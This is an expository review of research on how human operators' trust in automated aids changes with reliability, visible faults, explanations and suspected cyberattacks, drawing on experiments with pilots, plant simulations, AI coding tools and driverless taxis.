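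The changes in trust also cannot simply add up. If people began at the same level, the averages in the table would put trust in a 90% aid about 47 points above trust in a 70% aid over 40 trials, but the actual gap was 25 points. Adjustments must shrink as people gain experience or approach the top of the scale.

Yang and colleagues describe a model from their group's related work that allows for this. It treats trust at any moment as following a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. Two running totals determine the distribution, one growing with each success and the other with each failure. Expected trust is the success total divided by the sum of the two.

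For example, suppose the success total is 35 and the failure total is 15, so trust is 70%. If a success adds 2 to the success total, trust rises to 71.2%. If a failure instead adds 3.5 to the failure total, trust falls to 65.4%. As the totals grow, each outcome changes trust less. At 175 and 75, trust is still 70%, but the same success raises it only to 70.2% and the same failure lowers it only to 69.0%. With these weights, trust in an aid that is right 80% of the time would settle at about 70%, because each failure counts for more than each success.

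This model works less well if people give extra weight to the most recent result. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. The aid's reliability changed without warning in most conditions. After each ship, participants learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that its next answer would be correct. Their estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it, and the latest result had a large effect on them.

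Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to data from 240 students. The best model overall combined a slow learning process with a fast one. Each process keeps an estimate of the automation's reliability and moves it part of the way towards each new result, about 1% to 4% of the way for the slow process and about 11% to 44% for the fast one. In this model, people normally use the slow estimate and switch to the fast one when the prediction error is large. If both estimates are 80%, for example, one failure would lower a slow estimate with a 3% rate to 78% and a fast one with a 35% rate to 52%.

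A model that weights old and new results equally, as the running totals do, did poorly. Participants also differed in how they learned. For 83% of participants, one of the models fitted clearly better than the others. Among these participants, a model with no learning fitted best for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition. An average learning curve may therefore describe few of the operators it averages.

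Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, modelled how trust affects reliance. They asked 245 people to predict other people's incomes with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 cases. Their model assigned each person to one of three hidden levels of trust, which could change after each case. It was better at predicting whether people would accept the advice than a model in which they weighed costs and benefits. In the trust model, feedback affected reliance directly as well as through trust.

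### When an aid gets better or worse

Most of this evidence concerns aids whose reliability stays the same, but Rittenberg and colleagues at Dalhousie University tested aids whose reliability changed steadily. In an online experiment, 98 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with the colours split 51 to 49. An aid gave its recommendation before each image appeared. Over 300 trials, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, changing by ten percentage points every 50 trials. Participants rated their trust every ten trials and were never told whether they or the aid were right.

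Trust fell steadily in the group whose aid improved from guessing to perfect accuracy. It also fell in the group whose aid got worse, but not at first. Yet participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability. More self-confident participants adjusted their trust more closely to the aid's reliability, perhaps because they felt better able to judge the aid.

In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable and became perfect by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that automation should be reasonably reliable before people start using it, and suggested about 70%. This is plausible, but they recruited the second group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two starting levels. In the first block, people with the 70% aid also trusted it less than people with the 50% aid had, which is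 hard to explain as a reaction to reliability.

Participants' accuracy is also a poor guide to whether they depended on the aid more as it improved, because someone who follows a fixed share of its recommendations will make better decisions when the recommendations are better. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, therefore measured dependence directly by having participants answer before seeing the recommendation and recording how often they switched when the aid disagreed.

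Among the 80 people Holland and colleagues analysed, trust stayed flat in both groups. Switching tended to increase as the aid improved and decrease as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly, but neither was significant on its own. The researchers take this as evidence that dependence can change independently of trust.

One possible reason people can depend more on a better aid, without trusting it more and without feedback, is that they are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. When a good aid disagrees with them, they are usually wrong and so more willing to switch. They are right more often when a poor aid disagrees, so they tend to keep their own answers. Dependence could then follow reliability a little even if nobody had judged how reliable the aid was.

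Feedback does not seem to solve the problem. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the experiment with 80 people and told them the correct answer after every trial. Those who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, but neither group's trust followed the changes in reliability. By the last block, the first group's aid was no better than chance, yet they still trusted it more than the other group trusted a perfect one.

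The students in the ship experiments also received feedback, and their estimates did follow reliability, with a lag. The tasks differed in several ways, and so did the questions. The students estimated the chance that the next answer would be correct, while the Dalhousie participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system. People may update a belief about correct outputs more readily than they update the general attitude that most trust scales measure. Researchers who want to measure that belief should probably ask about it directly.

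### Knowing when to rely

Even a perfectly accurate belief about an aid's overall reliability has limited value if the aid is good at some cases and bad at others. Suppose type A and type B cases are equally common, and an aid is right in 95% of type A cases and 50% of type B cases, so its overall reliability is 72.5%. The operator is right in 70% of each type.

| What the operator does | Share of cases in which they follow the aid | Correct decisions |
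|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0% | 70% |
| Always follows | 100% | 72.5% |
| Follows half the time at random | 50% | 71.25% |
| Follows only on type B | 50% | 60% |
| Follows only on type A | 50% | 82.5% |

An operator who knows only the overall figure should always follow the aid, and gains 2.5 points by doing so, while one who can tell the two types apart gains 12.5. The last three operators all follow the aid equally often, so an observer can't tell the best strategy from the worst by the rate of reliance alone.

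The operator doesn't need to sort the cases perfectly. An operator who recognises each type correctly 80% of the time, and follows the aid only when they think the case is type A, will be right in 78% of cases. One who sorts them perfectly will be right in 82.5%. If operators always followed the aid, its accuracy on type B would have to rise from 50% to 70% to match that.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people a similar opportunity. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, in sequences of 30 problems. Each person answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy.

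The doctors were right 74% of the time without help, and the simulated assistant about 71% of the time, so always following it would have made the average doctor slightly less accurate. But its stated confidence, which ranged from 50% to 95%, matched its accuracy. A doctor who followed it only when its confidence exceeded 74% could expect to be right about 79% of the time, assuming the doctor's own accuracy didn't vary with the assistant's confidence.

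Trust affected how well the doctors chose. When they disagreed with the assistant and their trust was high, they switched to its answer in 26% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Across the tasks, the correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated it by grouping all the answers by trust level and correlating the averages, which removes most of the variation between people and between cases. The figures therefore cannot be compared directly with the much lower average of 0.15 that Patton found, and they do not mean that a trust rating nearly determines what an individual will do next.

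The researchers then varied what the assistant displayed based on the user's latest trust rating. When trust was below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer, written in advance by GPT-4o, and users rejected fewer correct answers. When trust was above 8, the assistant gave reasons its answer might be wrong, and users accepted fewer errors. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help users whose trust was low. Supporting explanations worked less well when the assistant always displayed them, and the doctors' decisions then became less accurate.

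Srinivasan and Thomason found that these results carried over when they replaced the simulated assistant with a real language model. But the method requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the assistant at each moment. None of their attempts to infer this from the record of answers and outcomes could reliably identify when trust was too low or too high, so for now an assistant that adapts in this way would have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

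## What does a visible bug do to trust beyond lowering the success rate?

An aid that is right 99 times in a row and then fails once has a 99% success rate. Operators often lose more trust after a failure than the small drop in success rate would explain, and how much they lose depends partly on the kind of fault they see. This can be reasonable, because a fault may reveal something about the system that a count of failures leaves out.

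Raeth and Reising (1998), in "Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation", describe three ways a pilot's decision aid can go wrong. Such aids mostly use rules of thumb, so they give some false alarms and poor routes even when they work as designed. Hardware can fail, for instance when a circuit breaker trips. The aid can also have bugs, such as coding errors or wrong database entries. The pilot may see the same bad advice in all three cases. But occasional bad advice is normal for a rule of thumb, whereas a bug will often repeat its error whenever the same conditions return, and it may also affect outputs the pilot cannot check.

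### Faults in a simulated milk plant

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment was one of the first to track trust before and after a fault. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. Yang and colleagues recount that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. The researchers introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after the faults. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials.

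Lee and Moray summarised the pattern in an equation, which Raeth and Reising reprint. With the products multiplied out, it is:

trust now = 0.570 × (last trust) − 0.740 × (fault now) + 0.296 × (last fault) + 0.062 × (performance now) − 0.013 × (last performance)

Performance is a percentage of the best the operator and the automation could achieve together. Fault codes 1 to 4 stand for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% in the pump's response, and 0 means no fault.

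The equation has separate terms for faults and performance, so a fault lowers predicted trust even if the plant produces as much as before. The smallest fault immediately lowers trust by 0.74 points, as much as a 12-point drop in performance would. To see the effect over time, suppose performance stays at 70%, which gives a steady trust rating of about 8, and then the largest fault occurs.

| Trial | Predicted trust if the fault lasts one trial | Predicted trust if the fault continues |
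|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| First trial with the fault | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second trial | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Third trial | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Fourth trial | 7.8 | 4.1 |

After a brief fault, most of the lost trust returns on the next trial and the rest more slowly. If the fault continues and performance stays the same, trust keeps falling towards 3.8.

In the experiment, however, trust began to recover while a fault continued, according to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Under the equation, trust can recover during a fault only if performance improves, which could happen if operators learn to work around the fault. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, similarly advises that trust will grow if operators find ways to compensate for a tool's errors.

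Trust recovers completely in some studies but not in others. Jieun Lee writes that trust did not return to its earlier level in Lee and Moray's experiment, but cites studies of automated driving in which it did. In one of these, a car's request for the driver to take over lowered trust only briefly. A driver who gets clear notice and takes over safely also learns that the car can detect some situations it can't handle, which might explain the quick recovery.

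### Faults that do no harm

Lee and Moray's equation separates faults from performance statistically. Muir and Moray (1996) tested the difference more directly in two experiments with a similar plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

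Losing trust in a system over a harmless fault can be reasonable, because the fault may be harmless only under present conditions. For example, an officer who had discovered the mismatch between the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot before the cable failed would have had good reason to trust the navigation system less, despite its record of correct positions.

Muir and Moray also varied whether a pump's error was constant or random. According to Jieun Lee, their data showed that trust tended to grow with experience if the pump worked correctly or had a constant error, but not if the error varied. Jieun Lee's own version of the task shows why an error's pattern may matter more than its size. In one condition the pump always delivered 10% more than the operator asked for, and in another its output varied randomly around the requested value, with a standard deviation of 2%. An operator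 who wants 80 litres a second from the first pump can ask for 72.7 and get 80. Without any correction, the second pump will usually be closer to 80 than the first, but the operator cannot remove its error.

The replication only partly supports the original findings. Jieun Lee recruited 12 male students and analysed nine, excluding three who crashed the simulation by letting the plant's main vat run empty. Errors in the pump's response had no clear effect on overall trust, but errors in its display did. Trust ratings averaged 83 out of 100 for an accurate display and 75 for one with random errors. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and would not have done so after a standard correction for comparing three displays.

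The students may not have understood the faults. Nine of the 12 noticed something was wrong, but they could not say how errors in control differed from errors in display. They also used the automatic pump about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original study. A fault can change an operator's view of a system only as far as the operator can interpret the fault. Muir and Moray's samples were also very small, so neither study settles how large the effect is.

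Jieun Lee also ran a driving study to test whether people distinguish a system's known limits, such as poor lane detection in bad weather, from malfunctions, meaning unexpected mechanical or software errors. Lee predicted that trust would recover after a failure due to a known limit but not after a malfunction. Across the experiments, Lee concluded instead that users respond more to whether a failure creates a serious risk than to its type. This counts against the idea that operators routinely diagnose faults, since they may respond to the danger a fault reveals without working out its cause.

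### Does distrust spread to the rest of the system?

An operator who finds one fault has to decide which other parts of the system to doubt. In Muir and Moray's plant, distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust had functional specificity only down to the level of the component.

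Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, found that trust was less specific to each aid. Participants in a simulated flight task tracked a target while automated aids helped them monitor several gauges. When one aid was perfectly reliable and another was not, participants treated the perfect one much like the unreliable one. Keller and Rice concluded that people trust several aids as if they were one system.

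Both results may be right. A pump and a heater do visibly different jobs, so Muir and Moray's operators could learn about each one separately. Aids that watch neighbouring gauges do nearly the same job, so it is natural to assume they work the same way. Participants who were busy tracking a target may also have had little attention left to judge each aid separately.

How far distrust should spread depends on what the parts have in common. A bug in one aid is strong evidence about another that runs the same code, but weak evidence about one that a different team built with different sensors. Operators have difficulty judging this because displays rarely show what the parts share. The Royal Majesty's position alarm, for instance, looked like an independent check on the GPS but wasn't one.

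Air traffic controllers sometimes describe an even broader loss of trust. One comment in the EUROCONTROL review is that a tool "would never be trustworthy again if it failed". According to the review, controllers seem to treat trust as all or nothing, using a tool only when their confidence exceeds some level. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests why a single fault can have a lasting effect. A controller whose trust falls below that level stops using the tool, so they no longer see it work and have little chance to regain confidence. A smaller drop that leaves trust above the level won't show up in how the controller uses the tool.

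A less drastic option is to keep using the automation but watch it more closely. John Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, as did Muir and Moray. Closer monitoring is often the best response to an unexplained fault, since it protects the operator and provides evidence about whether the fault will recur.

### Errors on easy tasks

People lose more trust when a system fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, had participants look for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either the easy trials or the difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and its errors on easy trials were misses for some participants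 and false alarms for others.

In both experiments, people who had seen the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, which made their overall performance worse. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, although they usually affect compliance and reliance differently.

This reaction rests on a sensible inference. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that an aid has a serious defect, and expects the following error rates.

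| | Sound aid | Defective aid | Chance of a defect after one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult case | 1 error in 10 | 1 error in 5 | About 10% |
| Easy case | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 20 | About 72% |

A single error counts the same in the success rate whether the case is easy or difficult, but an error on an easy case makes a defect more likely than not. An error on a difficult case is only weak evidence of a defect, because aids without defects make such errors too.

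The inference holds only if what is easy for a person is also easy for a machine. An aid that compares shapes may miss a target in plain view because it is at an odd angle, but still find camouflaged targets better than people do. Its error rate on easy cases is then a poor guide to its value on difficult ones. The participants in Madhavan and colleagues' experiments seem to have made this mistake, since they rejected the aid's advice on the trials where they needed help most.

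Yang and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect in their picture-memory test. When both the aid and the participant's final answer were wrong, trust fell slightly more if the participant had first chosen correctly, though the difference was only marginally significant. This could also have happened because the aid's advice led some people to give up a correct answer, and they may have resented that more than the aid's failure at an easy task.

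### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

If the effect of a fault depends on what operators think it means, explaining the fault should change the effect. Dzindolet and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003) with students who looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. The students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might make mistakes. Students given the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more.

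In Dzindolet and colleagues' study, explaining the aid's errors led students to trust it more, even when it did not deserve that trust. The explanation apparently made errors seem normal but did not give students a reliable way to tell which answers were wrong. The result is therefore evidence that explanations raise trust, but not that they improve calibration.

*The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* (Hoffman, Lee and colleagues, 2009) suggests that explanations matter partly because people who lack the information to explain a machine's behaviour will make up an explanation anyway. An operator who sees an unexplained false alarm may conclude that the sensor is broken, when the designer set a low threshold on purpose. The operator's trust will then depend on the invented explanation instead of the system's actual capability.

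The timing of an explanation also seems to matter. Jieun Lee's review of driving research cites a study in which information given before a failure led to higher trust than similar information given afterwards. In two other studies, however, drivers who learned about a car's limits in advance trusted it less at first. These findings are compatible because a warning can lower trust before the car fails and also make the failure less surprising.

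Designers who want trust to be accurate should explain when a tool fails as well as why. The EUROCONTROL review makes this point about air traffic control. It says it aims for an appropriate level of trust, and notes that training should sometimes lead controllers not to trust a system. Controllers should know when a tool is likely to be wrong, such as the conditions that cause nuisance alerts in the software that warns of conflicts between aircraft. They can then discount the likely nuisance alerts and still act on the rest.

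### Expecting every system to fail

Experienced users may distrust a system before they see a fault in it, because they already expect one. Hoffman and colleagues describe a study in which interviewers asked expert weather forecasters whether they trusted their technology. Many immediately answered, "Never!" Hoffman and colleagues call this attitude *antitrust* and define it as confidence, to the point of certainty, that the technology will fail, frustrate its users and force them to find workarounds.

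In Hoffman and colleagues' description of antitrust, the user may accept that some of the automation's actions are correct while anticipating that others will not be. This differs from expecting the next output to be wrong. If a tool is right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 63% over 1,000 uses and more than 99% over 5,000. A forecaster who consults the tool 20 times a day will reach 5,000 uses in 250 days, and so can be almost certain that it will fail within about a year and still be right to believe what it shows today.

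Hoffman and colleagues are inconsistent about whether antitrust is a mistake. They introduce it as a sceptical assessment that can prompt people to adapt, but later equate it with unjustified mistrust and contrast it with justified "skeptical trust". The forecasters were experts who said they never trusted the technology but worked with it anyway. The essay gives no figures on how well they used it, so their answers do not settle whether antitrust is a mistake.

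Whether the attitude is good calibration depends on what the user does with it. "Never" is a poor answer if it applies equally to a tool that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time, because it then has no resolution in Lee and See's sense. It also does harm if it leads forecasters to ignore a model that predicts better than they do. But a forecaster who expects failure may keep a second source of information, learn the conditions in which each model goes wrong, and correct for them. Such a person says "never" about the technology in general but relies on it selectively. The officers of the Royal Majesty, by contrast, had high general trust and no independent check.

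Antitrust is most useful when failures are rare, harmful and hard to see, because users then get few warnings from experience. It is less useful when errors are frequent and obvious, because users will learn about them anyway. It also doesn't settle how much checking is worthwhile, which depends on the effort checking takes and the harm an error would do.

### Bugs in AI-written code

Programmers who use AI assistants see bugs regularly, and many have become wary without giving up the tools. In the 2025 *Developer Survey* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, while 46% distrusted it. The most common frustration, reported by 66%, was solutions that are almost right, and 45% complained about the time it takes to debug AI-generated code.

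Code that is almost right is harder to judge than an error on an easy task, because it looks like working code until somebody tests the case in which it fails. A programmer who finds one subtle bug has reason to suspect others, including in code that has already passed review. General wariness is a reasonable response, although the survey cannot show that experience of bugs caused it.

People can notice and reject a tool's faulty outputs and still misjudge its overall value. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or prohibited AI on 246 tasks that 16 developers did in their own projects. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they evidently noticed many problems. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20%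 faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current productivity, but developers who check individual outputs closely may still misjudge a tool's overall effect.

In a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar benefits if this gap looks alarming, and the two answers do not necessarily conflict. Developers who don't fully trust the code may have only slight doubts, and some may be relying on later tests and reviews, as Baltes and colleagues describe.

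Checking selectively can also be sensible. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds any bug, and a bug that gets through takes five hours to repair. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of a bug is greater than 1 in 60. It is worth checking complex changes that contain a bug one time in 10, but not simple ones that contain a bug one time in 200. A bug in a complex change is a reason to check similar changes more carefully, but a bug in a simple change is rarer and more informative, because it suggests that the developer has misjudged which changes are safe to skip.

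## What changes when operators think a system has been compromised?

In 2009, Hoffman and colleagues asked how people should calibrate their trust in technology that may be compromised, and how they can keep working with it in the meantime. These questions are harder to answer for attacks than for bugs. Operators usually learn how far to trust a system by watching it succeed and fail, but an attacker can let it succeed until a failure would do the most harm.

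Few researchers have studied how operators respond when they suspect a system has been compromised. In *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on deliberate attempts to make AI systems go wrong and found nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use the systems. The true number is likely higher, because the list probably leaves out much of the work in human factors journals. Still, the direct evidence on operators comes from a handful of mostly small experiments.

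### How a compromise differs from a bug

A bug causes an error whenever the right conditions arise, whether or not the error does any harm, but an attacker can choose when errors happen. Suppose one use of a system in every 1,000 is critical, and each of two systems makes one error per 1,000 uses. If a bug causes the errors in one system at random, any given critical use has a one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong. If an attacker causes the errors in the other, every critical use can go wrong, even though both systems are 99.9% reliable.

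Bugs and breakdowns are also easier to think through than cyberattacks. *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a leaking hydraulic system. Pilots expect a low-pressure warning, perhaps followed by a low-fluid warning, and know parts of the wing will move more slowly on landing. In a cyberattack, they do not know which indications to believe, whether their checklists will help or what will happen next.

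An independent second source protects well against bugs, because two separately built systems are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time, but it protects less well against someone who can tamper with both. For example, the Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty could have exposed the GPS error, but not if an attacker had altered its positions to match the false GPS ones.

Repairs are also less reassuring after an intrusion. An intruder can try again after the security team removes the malicious software, whereas a bug is gone once a programmer corrects it. Hoffman and colleagues describe computer security as an endless game of catch-up and conclude that "the window of vulnerability never closes".

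### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an operator has checked 500 outputs and all were correct. If a bug made 2% of outputs wrong at random, the chance of this record would be 0.98^500, or about 0.004%, so the record is very strong evidence against such a bug. But a compromised system that behaves normally until the attacker acts would produce the same record as a sound one. Hoffman and colleagues note that clever adversaries try to keep a network working so that they can manipulate its data unnoticed.

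The table below shows how the operator's beliefs should change. The starting probabilities are illustrative, and a sound system is one that makes no errors.

| The system is | Probability before | Chance of 500 correct outputs | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 89% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Buggy, with a 2% error rate | 10% | 0.004% | Less than 0.001% |
| Compromised but dormant | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

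The operator can now mostly disregard the possibility of a bug. The probability of a compromise has gone up slightly, because a bug is now less likely and the probabilities must still add up to one. A sound system is still 89 times as likely as a compromised one, as it was before the 500 outputs, and another 50,000 correct outputs would not change that ratio.

A clean record is some evidence against compromise if an attacker would probably have acted by now. Suppose half of all attackers would strike within the first 500 outputs. A record of 500 clean outputs would then cut a 1% probability of compromise to about 0.5%. But operators rarely know how long an attacker would wait, and the most dangerous attackers may wait the longest.

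A bug that appears only in rare conditions can also leave a system with a clean record for years, as happened on the Royal Majesty. Testers can find such a bug by creating those conditions, but an attacker who knows about a test can make sure the system passes it.

A dormant compromise is a problem for anyone who learns to trust a system from experience. In Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment, trust grew with each success. Trust that develops this way will grow just as quickly in a system with a dormant compromise as in a sound one, and will be highest just before the attack.

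### What an alert can show

Operators need evidence of compromise that does not come from the system's outputs, such as alerts from intrusion detection software. Suppose 1% of systems are compromised, and the software gives an alert for 90% of compromised systems and 5% of sound ones. Among 10,000 systems, it gives alerts for 90 of the 100 compromised systems and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 585 alerts come from compromised systems, so an alert raises the probability of compromise from 1% to about 15%.

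The detector's silence is informative as well. It lowers the probability to about 0.1%, provided that the attacker has not also disabled the detector.

| What the operator knows | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 1% |
| The detector is silent | 0.1% |
| The detector has given an alert | 15% |
| A second, equally good and independent detector has also given an alert | 77% |
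| The detector has given an alert, and the starting probability was 10% | 67% |

An alert is much more likely to be real if there was already reason to expect an attack. A second alert also makes an attack much more likely, but only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. Two copies of the same software would tend to give the same false alarms.

If an alert raises the probability that a system has been compromised to 15%, the operator needs to find out more. The system is probably fine, so concluding that it has been compromised would be wrong, but the risk is 15 times what it was before the alert, which is too high to carry on as usual.

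### Do alerts make operators suspicious?

Psychologists call something like this state of mind suspicion. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) consider it related to trust and distrust but distinct from them. In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, they observed that researchers had written a great deal about trust and distrust in automation but little about suspicion. In their theory, people are suspicious when they are uncertain, think that somebody may intend harm, and are actively thinking about what lies behind the information, all at the same time.

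Operators are suspicious when they are uncertain about a system and think ill will may be involved, possibly that of an intruder who has taken it over. An operator who only wonders whether a sensor is broken doesn't imagine any ill will, and one who is sure that hackers control the system distrusts it, because no uncertainty remains. Suspicion also differs from the antitrust of the weather forecasters, who expected their technology to fail but not to deceive them.

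Gay, Horowitz and colleagues applied the theory in an experiment with 32 air force officers (*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, 2019). The officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated missions while an automated aid called a sentinel watched for cyberattacks. The sentinel sometimes missed an attack or gave a false alarm.

An alert alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but an actual attack did, whether or not the sentinel issued an alert. *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* (Gay, 2017), a doctoral dissertation on the same subject, proposes that an alert prompts people to look more widely for information, and what they find may then make them suspicious. If so, the officers treated the alert as a reason to investigate and not as proof, much as they should according to the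 calculation above.

The researchers rated 95.3% of the officers' responses to false alarms as highly desirable. The officers took longer to respond to missed attacks, and 17.2% of those responses were rated less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliance, although many of the officers had noticed something was wrong. Gay and colleagues point out that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems rather than suspect them. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 64, or two missions per officer, so the over-reliance figure probably represents 14 responses.

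More suspicious officers also performed worse, but suspicion may not have been the cause. An unannounced attack makes a mission harder and also raises suspicion, so differences between missions could explain the correlation. Suspicion's effect on speed is also unclear. The article links suspicion with slower responses, while the dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which would normally mean faster responses.

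Gontar and colleagues tested a much vaguer warning on 22 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For half of them, an attack made the instrument's needle swing round eight miles before the beacon, as if they had just passed over it. The other half saw the needle behave normally.

Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. They also flew three distractor flights, one before these two, one between them and one after. For the warning, an air traffic controller said the aircraft might be under a cyberattack that had compromised its systems. The controller then banned further radio contact, so the pilots could not ask what this meant.

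After the researchers excluded one pilot, 21 remained. The table shows how many of them turned at the right time.

| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Attack | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The warning seems to have helped pilots who were under attack and confused those who were not. Neither effect is statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. Pilots under attack turned at the wrong time on 9 of 20 approaches, compared with 3 of 22 for the others, and this difference is significant. These numbers do not measure how often real pilots would cope, because the researchers deliberately made the problem hard enough that about half the participants would fail.

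Workload followed a similar pattern. Pilots rated their workload at 24 out of 100 when there was neither an attack nor a warning, and at 49 when there was an unannounced attack. A false alarm raised the rating from 24 to 37, while a correct warning lowered it from 49 to 42. The false alarm also reduced the share of viewing time that pilots spent on the instruments showing speed, altitude and attitude, from about 60% on a normal approach to 39%.

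The air force officers coped with false alarms better than the pilots did, perhaps because they were in a better position to check them. A false alarm does little harm if the operator can check it and find nothing wrong. The pilots had a vague warning and nobody to ask, and they were flying the aircraft by hand. They said afterwards that they would have liked the controller to tell them which components the attack affected and what the consequences might be. Gontar and colleagues recommend warnings that include which system is affected and how certain the threat is.

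Gontar and colleagues also recommend training, because the pilots did not consider an attack when they tried to work out what had gone wrong. The researchers explain this with a model of how people detect deception. A person notices something that does not fit their expectations, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one and then reaches an overall judgment, so an operator who never thinks of an attack cannot test for it.

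The model also shows that suspicion has limits. *Enhancing the understanding of suspicion development across time* (Barelka, Bobko and Wesselmann, 2023) includes discrepancies from what people expect among the cues that might make them suspicious. A dormant compromise creates no discrepancy, so even a well-trained operator has no reason to start looking for it.

### Does hostile intent lower trust further?

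A system under attack usually misbehaves, and misbehaviour lowers trust whatever its cause. To find out whether suspected intent has an effect of its own, researchers would have to show people the same misbehaviour with different explanations. No experiment on attacked systems has done this cleanly, but some results are suggestive.

The pilots in the Munich simulation rated their trust from 1 to 7 on the scale by Jian and colleagues. Among pilots who received no warning, the average was 5.49 for those who experienced no attack and 3.95 for those who did. Belief in an attacker cannot explain this large difference, since the pilots did not think of an attack. They saw an instrument give a false indication and trusted the aircraft less. This loss of trust in the aircraft was unwarranted, because the researchers had simulated tampering with the beacon on the ground.

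A warning that somebody might have compromised the aircraft did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in it, whether or not the needle misbehaved. With about ten pilots in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. By chance, pilots in the attack group also had far more experience, averaging about 6,060 flight hours compared with 950 in the other group. Experience would probably help a pilot deal with a misleading needle, so the imbalance may have hidden some of the attack's effect on decisions. It is harder to guess how the imbalance affected trust.

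Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, compared a silent attack with an openly hostile one. In a driving simulator, 50 people rode in a driverless taxi through a virtual copy of Coventry. Each took three rides, in varying order. One ride was normal, in another the taxi changed its route without explanation, and in the third the taxi's tablet froze and displayed a demand for payment to resume the trip. After each ride, they answered questions on scales from 1 to 5.

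| Average rating | Normal ride | Unexplained route change | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks lowered trust, and the difference between their effects was not statistically significant. Alam and colleagues suggest that once something has damaged trust even slightly, a more severe incident does little further harm in the short term. This may be right, although trust could have fallen much further on a scale that goes down to 1.

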